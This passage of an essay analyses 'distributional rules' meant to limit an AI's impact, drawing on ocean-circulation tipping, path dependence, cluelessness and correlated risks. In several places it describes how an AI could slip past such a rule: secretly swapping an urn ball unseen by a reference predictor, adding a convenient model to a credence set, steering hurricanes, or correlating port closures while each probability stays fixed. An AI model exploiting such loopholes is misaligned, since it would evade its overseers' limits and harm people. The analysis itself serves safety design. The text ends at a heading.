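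The Atlantic overturning circulation may have two stable states. It carries warm, salty surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. The salt makes the northern water dense enough to sink, which keeps the circulation going. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, the northern water becomes lighter, and the circulation may stay weak.

Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues (2026), in *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability*, looked for the boundary between strong and collapsed circulation in a detailed model of the world's oceans. At 26 degrees north, the model's strong circulation moves about 21 million cubic metres of water a second, and its collapsed circulation moves almost none. The researchers averaged the two states, ran the model from the result to see which way it went, and repeated this until they had two similar starting states that ended differently.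 One started at 7.6 million cubic metres a second and the other at 7.2 million. Both fell below 4 million within five years, and then one recovered while the other collapsed.

Whenever the two runs drifted too far apart, the researchers averaged them again, a procedure called edge tracking. After about 1,050 simulated years, the runs had followed the boundary to an edge state with a circulation of about 3.2 million cubic metres a second.

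They also found a possible warning sign. Near the edge state, the effects of heat and fresh water on the density of the northern surface water almost cancel. The circulation recovers if the surface fluxes make the water denser on balance and collapses if they make it lighter. The model has no changing weather or sea ice, so the real boundary is probably more complicated.

Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, used a coarser model that does include weather and sea ice. They ran it ten times under each of three carbon dioxide scenarios, from slightly different starting states. The circulation survived under low emissions and collapsed in every run under high emissions. Under intermediate emissions, it survived in some runs and collapsed in others, although all ten had the same carbon dioxide at every date. Whether it survived changed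 global warming by up to 1 degree. Börner and colleagues warn against treating these runs as forecasts, but runs of a more detailed NASA model split in a similar way under the same scenario.

A cooling fan could change which of those runs collapse, just as it can change which runs have rain. Collapse would be a far more serious effect than rain, but the distributional rule should still permit the fan if the share of runs that collapse stays the same.

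The general calculation averages over an uncertain starting state. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the circulation collapses from state $x$ and 0 if it survives, and let $\rho(x)$ be the density of possible starting states. If a nudge moves every starting state by $\Delta$, the chance of collapse becomes

$$P_\Delta = \int h(x)\,\rho(x-\Delta)\,dx.$$

The function $h$ jumps at the boundary, but $\Delta$ appears only inside $\rho$, so if $\rho$ is smooth, the probability changes smoothly with $\Delta$. For any one starting state, the outcome still changes abruptly or not at all.

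The chance of collapse can change smoothly with the size of the nudge and still change a lot. If the starting state has a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, a small nudge of size $\Delta$ can change the chance of collapse by up to about $0.4\Delta/s$. The limit is 0.0004 for a nudge of a thousandth of a standard deviation and 0.38 for a nudge of one standard deviation. These limits are the total variation distances between the starting distributions with and without the nudge. In a mixing system, this difference would fade from the distribution of any coarse variable, but here some of it can last forever.

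Even a 0.0004 increase in the probability of a collapse may be too much. If the collapse would do $10 trillion of damage, that increase has an expected cost of $4 billion. A rule that ignores all changes in probability below 0.001 would allow it, so the rule should count the expected damage from tipping, just as it should count expected deaths from a poison.

Better knowledge of the starting state makes $s$ smaller, so an AI with good measurements of the ocean could be responsible for a large change in probability where a less informed one would be responsible for almost none. How much the measurements help depends on the shape of the boundary. Mehling, Börner and Lucarini (2023), in *Limits to predictability of the asymptotic state*, explain that the boundary can be fractal, with states that lead to the two outcomes finely intermingled. If we know a starting state to within $\varepsilon$,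 the share of states near the boundary whose outcome we can't predict is proportional to

$$\varepsilon^\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 for a smooth boundary and close to 0 for an extremely intricate one. In Lucarini and Bódai's model of the snowball Earth, $\alpha$ is about 0.02. Making the measurements ten times more precise then shrinks the unpredictable share by less than 5 per cent, and halving it would take an improvement of about $10^{15}$.

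The distributional rule is easier to obey when the boundary is intricate. A small nudge near such a boundary may well decide whether the planet ends up warm or frozen, but no realistic AI could foresee which, so the probabilities it assigns to the two outcomes would hardly change. A smooth boundary is more dangerous, because an AI could learn which side the ocean is on and push it across.

A tester can detect several attractors by starting one model from very different states under the same conditions and checking whether the averages stay apart however long the runs last. Another sign is hysteresis. If the tester slowly adds fresh water to a simulated North Atlantic until the circulation collapses, then slowly removes it, the circulation recovers only after the fresh water has fallen well below the level that caused the collapse. An ensemble that starts entirely in one basin, far from the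 boundary, would show neither sign.

### Very large responses near a threshold

A system can respond in proportion to a forcing and still respond enormously. This happens when little pulls it back after a disturbance, as a simple formula shows. Let $x$ be an outside variable that carries over a share $c$ of its value from one year to the next:

$$x_{t+1} = cx_t + b + \text{noise}.$$

As with the dry and wet days, a constant push $b$ eventually shifts the average by $b/(1-c)$. In the table, $b$ is 0.001 and each year's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

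| Share carried over, $c$ | Years for a one-off nudge to halve | Shift in the long-run average | Natural standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.017 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.056 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.18 |

From the first row to the last, the shift in the average grows 500-fold, but the total variation distance grows only about 26-fold because the natural fluctuations grow too. A rule based on total variation distance is therefore less sensitive to an approaching threshold than one based on averages, which is a disadvantage if the harm depends on how far the average moves.

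Halving the push would still halve the shift in every row, so a test for linearity would not reveal the problem. Using a response measured at $c = 0.5$ after $c$ has risen to 0.99 would underestimate the shift by a factor of 50. An amount of waste heat that was harmless when the designers wrote the rule might do serious damage later.

In a real system, the range over which the response is linear also shrinks as the threshold gets closer. Lucarini and Bódai explain that response theory works only within some range of forcings, which can be extremely small. They add that it fails near a critical transition, where an attractor may disappear by colliding with the boundary of its basin.

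Lucarini, Pavliotis and Zagli (2020), in *Response Theory and Phase Transitions for the Thermodynamic Limit*, list rising variance and longer correlation times among the usual early warnings. Both appear in the table, where natural fluctuations grow and nudges fade more slowly as $c$ approaches 1. A monitor could track both in the undisturbed world and tighten the limit on the AI's forcing as they increase.

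These warnings are reliable only if conditions change slowly enough for the system to stay near its long-run statistics. Börner and colleagues doubt that this holds for the Atlantic circulation while carbon dioxide is rising at its current rate. The warnings also cannot show which runs of a split ensemble will collapse.

Lucarini and colleagues also describe a kind of threshold that some of these signs can miss. They consider a very large number of identical units, each drawn towards the average of them all. Models like this describe oscillators that fall into step and people who adopt one another's opinions. Suppose a push of $b$ would move each unit by $rb$ if the average stayed fixed. When the average moves by $m$, it pulls every unit with an additional push of $\theta m$. Then $m = r(b + \theta m)$, so

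$$m = \frac{rb}{1-r\theta}.$$

If $r\theta$ is 0.99, the units move 100 times as far as they would without the extra pull. As $r\theta$ approaches 1, the response grows without limit, but a suitably chosen variable still has an ordinary correlation time. A tester who monitored only that variable would get no warning. It is safer to push the whole collection slightly and measure how far its average moves.

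### Memory that outlasts the rule

Lorenz used a third term, "almost intransitive", for systems that have only one set of long-run statistics but can stay in one regime for a very long time before moving to another. Records from two such stretches may look as if they came from different climates.

Parts of the climate could behave like this. Ghil and Lucarini stress that the air, the oceans and the ice change on very different timescales. The deep ocean and the ice sheets can take thousands of years to adjust. If an AI changes the ocean once, the weather above may respond for centuries as if to a lasting forcing.

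Mehling and colleagues studied an extreme case in a model with five variables, three for a fast, chaotic atmosphere and two for a slow ocean. They increased the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic slightly beyond the point where the strong circulation stops being stable. The circulation eventually collapsed in every run, but only after about 20,000 years on average. Its lifetimes followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of collapse in the next century is about 0.5 per cent however long the circulation has already lasted.

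If an AI's forcing caused that increase, and the circulation would otherwise have lasted, the AI's effect depends on the date at which the rule compares the two worlds.

| Time after the forcing begins | Change in the chance of a collapsed circulation |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.005 |
| 1,000 years | 0.05 |
| 20,000 years | 0.63 |
| Long-run statistics | 1 |

A rule based on long-run statistics would treat this AI as if it had destroyed the circulation. That seems too harsh, because people would have thousands of years to reduce the flow of fresh water. But a rule that covers only the next century would not penalize the AI for leaving the circulation unable to last. The rule's writer could set separate limits for several dates, and could give some weight to a loss of stability even if a collapse is unlikely soon. Mehling and colleagues estimate that, in their model, the flow can exceed the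 critical level by a little under 1 per cent before the chance of collapse within 100 years reaches 5 per cent.

Such delays also occur in a more realistic model. Börner and colleagues held carbon dioxide at 460 parts per million, where they believe the strong circulation is no longer stable, and started 11 runs from similar states. The circulation collapsed after 400 to 500 years in some runs, lasted over 6,000 years in others, and had not collapsed after 7,000 years in two. Some of the collapses were abrupt and came without apparent warning. In one run of the NASA model, the circulation stayed weak until the year 2500 and later recovered, so anyone who stopped that run in 2500 could have mistaken a long delay for a permanent collapse.

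Longer runs help distinguish slow memory from several attractors. If the difference between two ensembles started from different ocean states shrinks as the runs continue, the system has a slow memory; if it never shrinks, the system has several attractors. A tester with only a century of simulation may be unable to tell which is true, but can still apply a rule about that century. The tester can compare the probabilities for dates within the century, using starting states that match what we know about today's ocean. The comparison fails only if the tester replaces those probabilities with the model's long-run statistics.

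### Why a large system may still respond smoothly

Climate scientists use linear response successfully, even though a system as simple as the logistic map lacks it. They often appeal to Gallavotti and Cohen's chaotic hypothesis, the assumption that on large scales a chaotic system with many variables behaves like the uniformly hyperbolic systems for which Ruelle proved his formula.

Wormell and Gottwald argue that the hypothesis wouldn't be enough to guarantee linear response even if it were true. It applies to one system at a time, but a forcing involves two, in this case the world with the AI and the world without it. Even if each is indistinguishable from some well-behaved system, the hypothesis doesn't establish how those two well-behaved systems are related. Linear response requires the statistics to change smoothly from one to the other.

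They looked for a different justification in a model where many small variables drive a large one. The large variable $Q$ follows a logistic map whose parameter changes at every step:

$$Q_{n+1} = (3.91 + 0.05\,Z_n)\,Q_n(1-Q_n), \qquad Z_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_n^{(j)}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of small variables, and $\phi_n^{(j)}$ is the zero-mean contribution of variable $j$ at step $n$. Each small variable follows a slightly modified logistic map with its own parameter between 3.8 and 3.9. The forcing raises all these parameters by the same small amount. Wormell and Gottwald chose this system as a worst case, because neither the large variable nor any of the small ones has linear response by itself.

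They then tested whether the average of $Q$ changed linearly with the forcing. With 16 small variables, it did not. A linear response would have produced a misfit that large with a probability of about 0.00001. With 1,024 small variables, the corresponding probability was 0.27, so they found no evidence against linearity.

Two kinds of averaging explain this. The sum of many small chaotic contributions behaves like random noise, which smooths out the spikes in the distribution of $Q$. The properties of that noise also have to vary smoothly with the forcing. Let $\Phi(a)$ be one of those properties for a small variable with parameter $a$, and let $\nu(a)$ be the density of parameters across the whole collection. A forcing $\varepsilon$ changes the average of $\Phi$ to

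$$\int \Phi(a+\varepsilon)\,\nu(a)\,da = \int \Phi(a)\,\nu(a-\varepsilon)\,da.$$

The forcing now appears only inside the smooth density $\nu$. This is the same calculation used to show that the chance of an ocean collapse varies smoothly, but with variety among the small variables in place of uncertainty about the starting state.

The small variables therefore have to differ from one another. If they all had the same parameter, their sum would still behave like noise, but a forcing could change its properties abruptly, because $\Phi$ isn't smooth. That case fits the chaotic hypothesis but has no linear response. With only 16 small variables, the distribution of $Q$ already looked almost the same as in the limit of infinitely many, yet the response wasn't linear. A model can reproduce today's statistics very well and still be misleading about how they would respond to an AI.

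Adding more small variables doesn't always help. Wormell and Gottwald also tried dividing the sum by $M$ instead of $\sqrt{M}$, which makes the noise fade as the number of variables grows. With 1,024 small variables, the response still passed the test for linearity, with a probability of 0.16. With 32,768 it failed, with a probability of about $10^{-40}$, because too little noise remained to smooth the large variable's own logistic map.

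Wormell (2021), in *Non-hyperbolicity at large scales of a high-dimensional chaotic system*, later found direct evidence against the chaotic hypothesis in a system whose parts are individually well behaved. Each part follows a smooth map that stretches small gaps by at least a quarter at every step, and all the parts influence one another through their average. In the limit of infinitely many parts, high-precision calculations showed a point where the direction in which gaps grow lines up with the direction in which they shrink, which can't happen in a uniformly hyperbolic system. Nearby systems should have the same defect. Feedback through a shared average can therefore create large-scale irregularity that none of the parts has. Wormell and Gottwald's model had no such feedback, because its small variables drove the large one but didn't react to it or to one another.

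The atmosphere has a huge variety of small motions, which Wormell and Gottwald's argument requires, but it also has feedback throughout. Wormell notes that linear response has worked for many models of the atmosphere and oceans, but that some models appear to respond non-smoothly over wide ranges of conditions. This evidence supports using linear response for large-scale variables such as global temperature, as long as the tester checks it at several strengths of forcing. The evidence is much weaker for using linear response on each of the millions of detailed variables that Armstrong and Levinstein would put on the list.

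Noise does not shorten a long memory, and it only partly solves the problem of several attractors. With enough noise, a system can cross from one basin to another, so in principle it has a single set of long-run statistics. But if it crosses only once every 100,000 years on average, a nudge across the boundary still determines the climate for any period that matters to people.

A smooth response can still be steep. Baladi expects the statistics of maps like the logistic map to vary smoothly when there is any random noise, but asks what happens to the slope as the noise shrinks to zero. If the slope grows without limit, a nearly noiseless system responds linearly only to extremely small forcings. A tester who adds extra noise to a model to make its statistics vary more smoothly could then underestimate the AI's effect on the real system.

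## Elections, markets and births: processes that do not forget

A chance event can put a government in office, spread one technology instead of another, or lead to the conception of a particular child. Unlike the weather, human affairs may have no long-run distribution to return to afterwards, so the effects of such an event may last forever. A game with coloured balls shows how much of the distributional rule still applies when there is no such distribution.

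### Pólya's urn

An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process. The mathematician George Pólya used this model to represent, among other things, the spread of infectious disease.

The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both are black is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The pattern continues for any number of draws. A particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds has a probability that doesn't depend on the order of the colours, and there are $\binom{n}{k}$ such sequences, so

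$$P(k \text{ reds}) = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Every number of reds from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the proportions less, so the share of red settles down. According to a theorem in Pemantle (2007), *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the share always converges, and its final value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. One urn might settle at 80 per cent red and another at 37 per cent.

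Suppose an AI jostles the urn just before the first draw, so that a different random ball comes out. If the ball is red instead of black, the urn continues with two reds and one black, and the expected final share of red is 2/3 instead of 1/3, an effect that never fades. But the AI could not predict either colour, so the final share is still equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The total variation distance is 0, and the AI has obeyed the distributional rule.

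If the AI instead adds a red ball before the first draw, the final share of red balls, $x$, has density $2x$ and mean 2/3. The total variation distance from an even spread is 1/4, because the chance that red ends up in the majority rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The doubling map, started from the same density, halved this distance at every step. In the urn the distance is permanent, and the chance of drawing red is 2/3 on every draw.

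The same extra ball matters less in a fuller urn.

| Balls of each colour at the start | Mean final share of red after adding one red | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.5025 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.50025 | 0.009 |

The distributional rule therefore still makes sense for a process without a climate. The proof that total variation distance cannot grow covers any process that follows the same law in both worlds, including the urn. An AI that leaves today's probabilities unchanged also leaves all later probabilities unchanged, but if it shifts today's probabilities, the shift may never shrink.

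This makes the choice of whose probabilities to use more important than it was for the weather. A public forecaster and an AI with good instruments may disagree about tomorrow's rain but agree about rain next year, whereas with the urn they might never agree. Suppose the AI sees that the first ball is black and secretly swaps it for a red one. By the AI's probabilities, the chance of a red majority rises from 1/4 to 3/4 and stays there. A reference predictor that cannot see the ball, and takes the swap for a random redraw, calculates a change of 0 at every date.

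### Urns that return to the same share

A small change to the rules gives the urn something like a climate, in that the long-run share of red no longer depends on past draws. In the "Balancing Process" described by Page (2006) in *Path Dependence*, the person adds a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn. The majority colour's share then tends to fall, and the share of red always approaches one half, although the colour of the next ball still depends on the past.

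Page gives an example from England under the early Stuarts, where men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat in a given year depended on who had held it before, but over a long period each eligible man held it about equally often. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, the economic historian Paul David reserves the term "path dependence" for processes, such as Pólya's urn, whose long-run distribution itself depends on their history.

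Page discusses a theorem that helps tell the two apart. A process has a single long-run distribution if it has a finite number of states, fixed odds of moving between them, and a way to get from any state to any other. Pólya's urn fails the last condition because it never returns to an earlier set of balls. Many human processes fail it too, because people don't unlearn inventions and deaths can't be reversed.

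A process can fail the test and still have only one long-run distribution. The Balancing Process never returns to an earlier set of balls, yet it always settles at the same share. But even a process with a single long-run share may keep the effects of an accident for an extremely long time. In a variant that Bernard Friedman studied in 1949, the person adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Pemantle observes that the share of red must eventually approach one half, even if the person adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. However, the expected distance from one half shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/1001}$, where $n$ is the number of draws, so halving it requires about $10^{150}$ times as many draws. In practice, a rule should therefore treat this urn like Pólya's.

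### Close elections

Some consequences of an election fade and others last. Suppose two parties compete, and whichever is in office has a 0.6 chance of winning the next election. An AI raises one party's chance of winning today's election by 0.1. That raises the party's chance of winning the next election by 0.02, and the one after that by 0.004. Within a few elections, the AI's intervention has almost no effect on which party governs.

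The effects of a government's actions may last much longer. Page summarizes the political scientist Jacob Hacker's account of how Americans came to get health insurance through their jobs. Wage controls in the Second World War stopped firms from raising pay but allowed them to offer benefits, so firms used health cover to compete for workers. Workers and unions came to expect it, more employers provided it, and a health system grew up to serve firms. The arrangement remained after the controls ended.

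A rule based only on which party will govern in 40 years would therefore miss most of the effects an AI could have by swaying an election now. The rule also needs to compare probabilities at the time of the election and include laws and institutions among its outside variables. This broader rule would still permit the breakfast that decided the contest between Alice and Bob, if the AI could not tell which breakfast favoured which candidate.

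### How a technology gets locked in

Economists call it lock-in when early choices commit a market to one technology. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled this with two technologies, A and B, and buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Once A is far enough ahead, every later buyer chooses it, including those who would naturally prefer B.

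Suppose it takes a lead of 20 buyers to lock the market in. Until then the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability, and the standard formula for such a random walk gives

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{20 + d}{40},$$

where $d$ is A's current lead. Starting from a tie, the market locks in after 400 purchases on average. An AI that delays some of the buyers without knowing what they prefer leaves A's chance at 0.5. If the AI makes one extra purchase of A at the start, A's chance rises to 0.525, and the AI has permanently changed the odds of which technology everyone uses.

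Arthur defines a small event as one outside an observer's knowledge. His observer knows everything about the buyers except their order of arrival, and he accepts that complete knowledge would presumably make the outcome predictable. An AI that knew the order would find that its extra purchase decides the winner in only one market out of 40. As with the weather, a better-informed AI faces a stricter rule, but here its advantage doesn't end after two weeks.

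Once the market has locked in, small subsidies or taxes no longer affect what people buy. So testing a purchasing AI in a mature market and finding no effect on market shares reveals little about what it would do in a new one. Forecasts can matter as much as purchases. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that lock-in can become more likely when buyers anticipate what later buyers will choose. An AI that publishes a prediction of which product will win could therefore help that product win.

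Not every market works this way. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because the best sites for dams run out. When both competing technologies have diminishing returns like this, Arthur's model ends with the same market shares whatever order the buyers come in.

The historical evidence for lock-in is disputed. Arthur's examples include petrol cars, which gained a small lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, and the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to stop typewriters from jamming. Klein (2007) replies in *Paul David on Path Dependence* that critics have seriously contested the facts of the best-known cases, including QWERTY, the victory of VHS over Betamax, and the choice between alternating and direct current. Much of that dispute is about whether an inferior product won, which is irrelevant to the distributional rule. What matters under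 the rule is whether a few early purchases could have produced a different winner. Even a superior product could owe its victory to those purchases.

### How much of history depends on accidents

Arthur quotes two extreme views on whether accidents change history. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, held in 1894 that without Napoleon, someone else would have filled his place. In 1921 the philosopher Benedetto Croce described the human world as drifting like clouds, often changed completely by unimportant events. In Arthur's models, accidents average out under constant or diminishing returns, as in Engels's view, but determine the outcome under increasing returns, as in Croce's.

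The answer also depends on how detailed the question is. Page suggests that which regions of the American West gained people in 1852 depended on where settlers had gone in the previous three years. But settlers would probably have reached California eventually, even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill.

The independent invention of calculus by Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz is some evidence for this. Suppose 20 mathematicians each have a 0.2 chance of making a particular discovery within 50 years. If one of them dies in an accident, the chance that somebody makes it falls only from 0.988 to 0.986. But a novel that only one person could write has no chance of existing if that person dies before writing it. By causing a single death, an AI might therefore have a negligible effect on whether someone discovers a particular theorem and a large effect on whether someone writes a particular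 book.

Nobody can rerun the nineteenth century without Napoleon, so these judgements rest on comparisons and thought experiments. Climate scientists can run a model 40 times, but for an outside variable such as "a major war before 2100", the AI has no ensemble that anyone has checked. The rule therefore has to rely on the probabilities that the AI or another forecaster assigns.

### Who is born

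Almost anything an AI does will eventually change which people exist. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* describes someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady cross the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds almost always means that a different sperm reaches the egg, so a different child is born. These children then affect when other people meet and conceive, and the changes multiply with each generation.

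In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used such effects to attack consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Shiller quotes Lenman's main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If only consequences count, Richard's act of mercy may have been terribly wrong.

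The example is less contrived than it looks, because most people of Angie's time who have any descendants in the twentieth century are ancestors of Hitler, and of many other people too. This follows from the number of Hitler's lines of descent going back to that time, which Shiller puts at around $2^{100}$, far more than the number of people alive then.

Lenman concluded that the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of an act's consequences and give us almost no idea whether the act is better than the alternative. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the resulting argument against consequentialism. If the theory were true, it would be almost impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But we do know that he acted wrongly, so the theory must be false.

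### Greaves's reply

In 2016 Greaves accepted much of this as a claim about actual consequences, and rejected two easy answers to it. The first is that an act's effects die away, which is implausible if the number of people affected keeps growing. The second is that the good and bad effects cancel out. Independent effects do partly cancel, but the remainder still grows with the number of effects.

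Suppose that helping the old lady does 1 unit of good, and that it also changes the identities of a million later people. Each replacement independently makes the world better or worse by 1 unit, with equal probability. The total effect of the replacements then has a standard deviation of 1,000 units, which is 1,000 times the benefit to the old lady. The chance that helping makes the world better overall is only 0.5004.

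The replacements still have an expected effect of zero, because each is as likely to do good as harm, so helping is better by exactly 1 unit in expectation. Greaves argues that this expected difference can guide our choices. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. We should give the two stories equal credence, so they cancel in the expected value, even though the actual effects may not cancel.

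This is the same order of operations as in the distributional rule. In the example, the average size of the difference between the two worlds is about 800 units, but their expected values differ by 1. A rule based on the average size of the difference would forbid helping anyone cross a road.

The same reasoning covers the identities of the children. Shiller estimates that any two parents can produce about 70 trillion combinations of chromosomes. If an AI delays a couple by a few seconds, they will almost certainly have a different child, but no combination becomes more likely, so the rule permits the delay. But if the AI advises a fertility clinic on which embryos to implant, or keeps a couple apart long enough to make a pregnancy less likely, it changes the probabilities, and the rule counts that change.

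Lenman objected in advance to this use of equal credences. It relies on the principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose we know only that someone will take a book with a plain cover from a shelf. If we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of 1/2, but if we list ten colours, it gets 1/10.

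If we gave up the principle of indifference entirely, an AI would have no reason to think a future dictator equally likely whether or not it runs its cooling fan, and the distributional rule would have no probabilities to compare. Greaves replies that the contradictions rule out only an unrestricted version of the principle. Everyone relies on some version of it in simple cases, such as tossing an unfamiliar coin, and the statistics of medical trials rely on one too. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) takes the middle position that the principle has no independent defence but that practical reasoning would be impossible without it.

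The rule depends on the principle more in some cases than in others. An AI can base its probability of rain next June on decades of records, and its probabilities for a child's chromosomes on the biology of reproduction. For the probability of a dictator in the twenty-second century, the AI has little more to go on than the symmetry between the two stories.

### Whether chance makes effects disappear

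Shiller offers a different reply, which doesn't depend on our ignorance. If the laws of nature involve real chance, and chance events are common, most acts soon stop affecting the probabilities of the broad kinds of future we care about. Shiller measures an act's effect on these probabilities by the "probability shift", which is total variation distance applied to a chosen list of categories.

The argument's premise is that the futures each act leaves open form an enormous random sample. There are about $10^{67}$ ways to order a deck of cards, and Shiller estimates that futures might have about $10^{31}$ different levels of overall value. If each order led to a different future, there would be about $10^{36}$ possible futures after one shuffle for each level of value. Two random samples of that size contain almost the same proportion of each kind of future, so sparing Angie and killing her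 should give nearly the same chance of a genocidal dictator 2,000 years later.

Shiller illustrates the fading with two coins, one of which lands heads 98 per cent of the time and the other tails 98 per cent of the time. Whenever a coin lands against its bias, the next toss uses the other coin. The choice of the first coin changes the probability of heads on the $n$th toss by $0.96^n$, which is 0.96 for the first toss and 0.017 for the hundredth, slightly more than the 0.01 that Shiller gives.

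Randomness alone does not erase the effect of an early change. Every draw from Pólya's urn is random, but changing the first ball from black to red produces a total variation distance of 0.5 that never shrinks. Each draw from the urn matters less than the one before, whereas every toss of Shiller's coins can redirect the series as much as the first. Shiller's argument therefore holds only if later events can undo earlier ones. That is plausible for a routine act like delaying a commuter, but Shiller allows that some special acts have lasting effects. An AI that helps draft a constitution or set a technical standard may be performing such an act.

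### When the uncertainty is not symmetrical

Greaves doesn't think equal credences solve every case. In what she calls complex cases, we have some reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one act to be better than those of another, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

The main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Its evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving those children also affects the size of the population, through the children themselves, their descendants, and parents who change how many children they have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments concern different things, so they aren't symmetric like the two stories about the dictator.

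Suppose an AI is deciding whether to distribute bed nets, and one of the outside variables is whether the region will have a severe water shortage in 2080. One reasonable model of population growth implies that the nets raise the chance of a shortage by 0.05. Another, in which families respond by having fewer children, implies that they lower it by 0.03. The rule forbids any change above 0.02 in either direction, so the AI would break it if either model were certainly right. But if the AI gives the first model a weight of $p$, the change in its overall probability is

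$$0.05p - 0.03(1-p) = 0.08p - 0.03,$$

and the rule permits the nets for any $p$ between 0.125 and 0.625. An AI that weighs the models equally may go ahead, and one that gives the first model a weight of 0.9 may not. Nothing in the evidence settles which weight is correct.

One response is to give the AI imprecise credences, a set of probability distributions instead of one. Greaves considers three ways of deciding what is permissible with such a set. On the liberal criterion, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better according to every distribution. On the restrictive criterion, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better according to any distribution, so there may be no permissible act. On the third, it is sometimes indeterminate whether an act is permissible, which Greaves thinks best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

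A distributional rule can adapt all three. The liberal version permits an act if the change is within the limit under at least one distribution in the set, so an AI could exploit it by adding a convenient model to the set. The restrictive version permits an act only if the change is within the limit under every distribution. Unlike Greaves's criterion, it always leaves the AI a permitted option if the baseline is doing nothing, because doing nothing then causes no change under any distribution. But it could forbid almost every important act. Under the third version, the AI could refer a case to a person whenever the change is within the limit under some distributions but not others.

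Such cases would be common. Greaves finds the same structure in a government's decision to go to war or raise taxes, and in a person's choice of a degree or a job. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, even the old lady's crossing might give an AI reasons on both sides that it cannot weigh.

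Joanna Burch-Brown, a philosopher who has also replied to Lenman, suggests judging kinds of acts instead of single ones. In Shiller's summary, we can know something about the typical consequences of a type of action even if we cannot trace the consequences of any one instance. This suits an AI that does the same thing many times. Researchers can compare birth rates in hundreds of districts that received bed nets with those in hundreds that did not, even though nobody can discover what one delivery will do to a region's population by 2080. The comparison can narrow the range of weights that the AI may reasonably give to each model.

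## Harms that the rule lets through

An AI can keep every listed probability within its limit and still do great harm. The list may leave out what matters, or the AI may offset one change with another. Harm may also add up from changes that are each too small to break the rule, whether one AI or many make them.

### Hurricanes aimed at factories

In another test case for low-impact rules, an AI again has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, or it can cool the building normally, which disturbs the weather and sends some hurricanes to uninhabited land of little value. It can also steer hurricanes at industrial countries until those countries can no longer emit greenhouse gases, which would cool the world and make the building easier to cool. The total number of hurricanes is nearly the same under all three options.

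Suppose ten hurricanes form every year, each normally with a 0.05 chance of striking an industrial region, and an attack steers all ten into industrial regions. If the number of hurricanes is the only weather variable on the list, the total variation distance for the attack is 0. If the list includes where they strike, the distance is almost 1, because the attack raises the chance that all ten hit industrial regions from about one in ten trillion to 1.

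Listing each place separately still doesn't prevent harm from many places being hit at once. Suppose a country has ten ports, and hurricanes close each port in one year out of ten, independently of the others. An AI changes the weather so that hurricanes close all ten ports in one year out of ten and none in the other years. Each port still has a 0.1 chance of closing each year, and the expected number of closures is still one a year. But the chance of losing all ten ports in the same year, which might cause a famine, has risen from one in ten billion to one in ten.

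The separate distributions are unchanged here, but the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of open and closed ports, has changed by a total variation distance of 0.65. Armstrong and Levinstein compare joint distributions, because each of their cells fixes the values of all the variables at once. But a joint distance over millions of variables also flags trivial disturbances, which is why the earlier compromise was to check each variable separately and add some important combinations.

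Checking every pair of variables would not be enough. Suppose a hospital has three generators that each fail independently in half of power cuts. All three fail together in one power cut in eight. If an AI makes the number of failures always odd, each generator still fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, but all three now fail together in one power cut in four. A million variables form about 500 billion pairs and 170 million billion triples, so nobody can check them all.

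It is more practical for the designers to list disasters, such as "no port is open" and "no generator works", and compare the probability of each with and without the AI. They can also train a program to tell simulated worlds with the AI from those without it, which may reveal combinations that nobody thought to list. If the joint distance is $D$ and half of the worlds contain the AI, the best possible program classifies a world correctly with probability $(1+D)/2$, which is 83 per cent for the ports. People then have to decide whether the differences it finds are harmful.

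### Curing cancer and keeping the death rate constant

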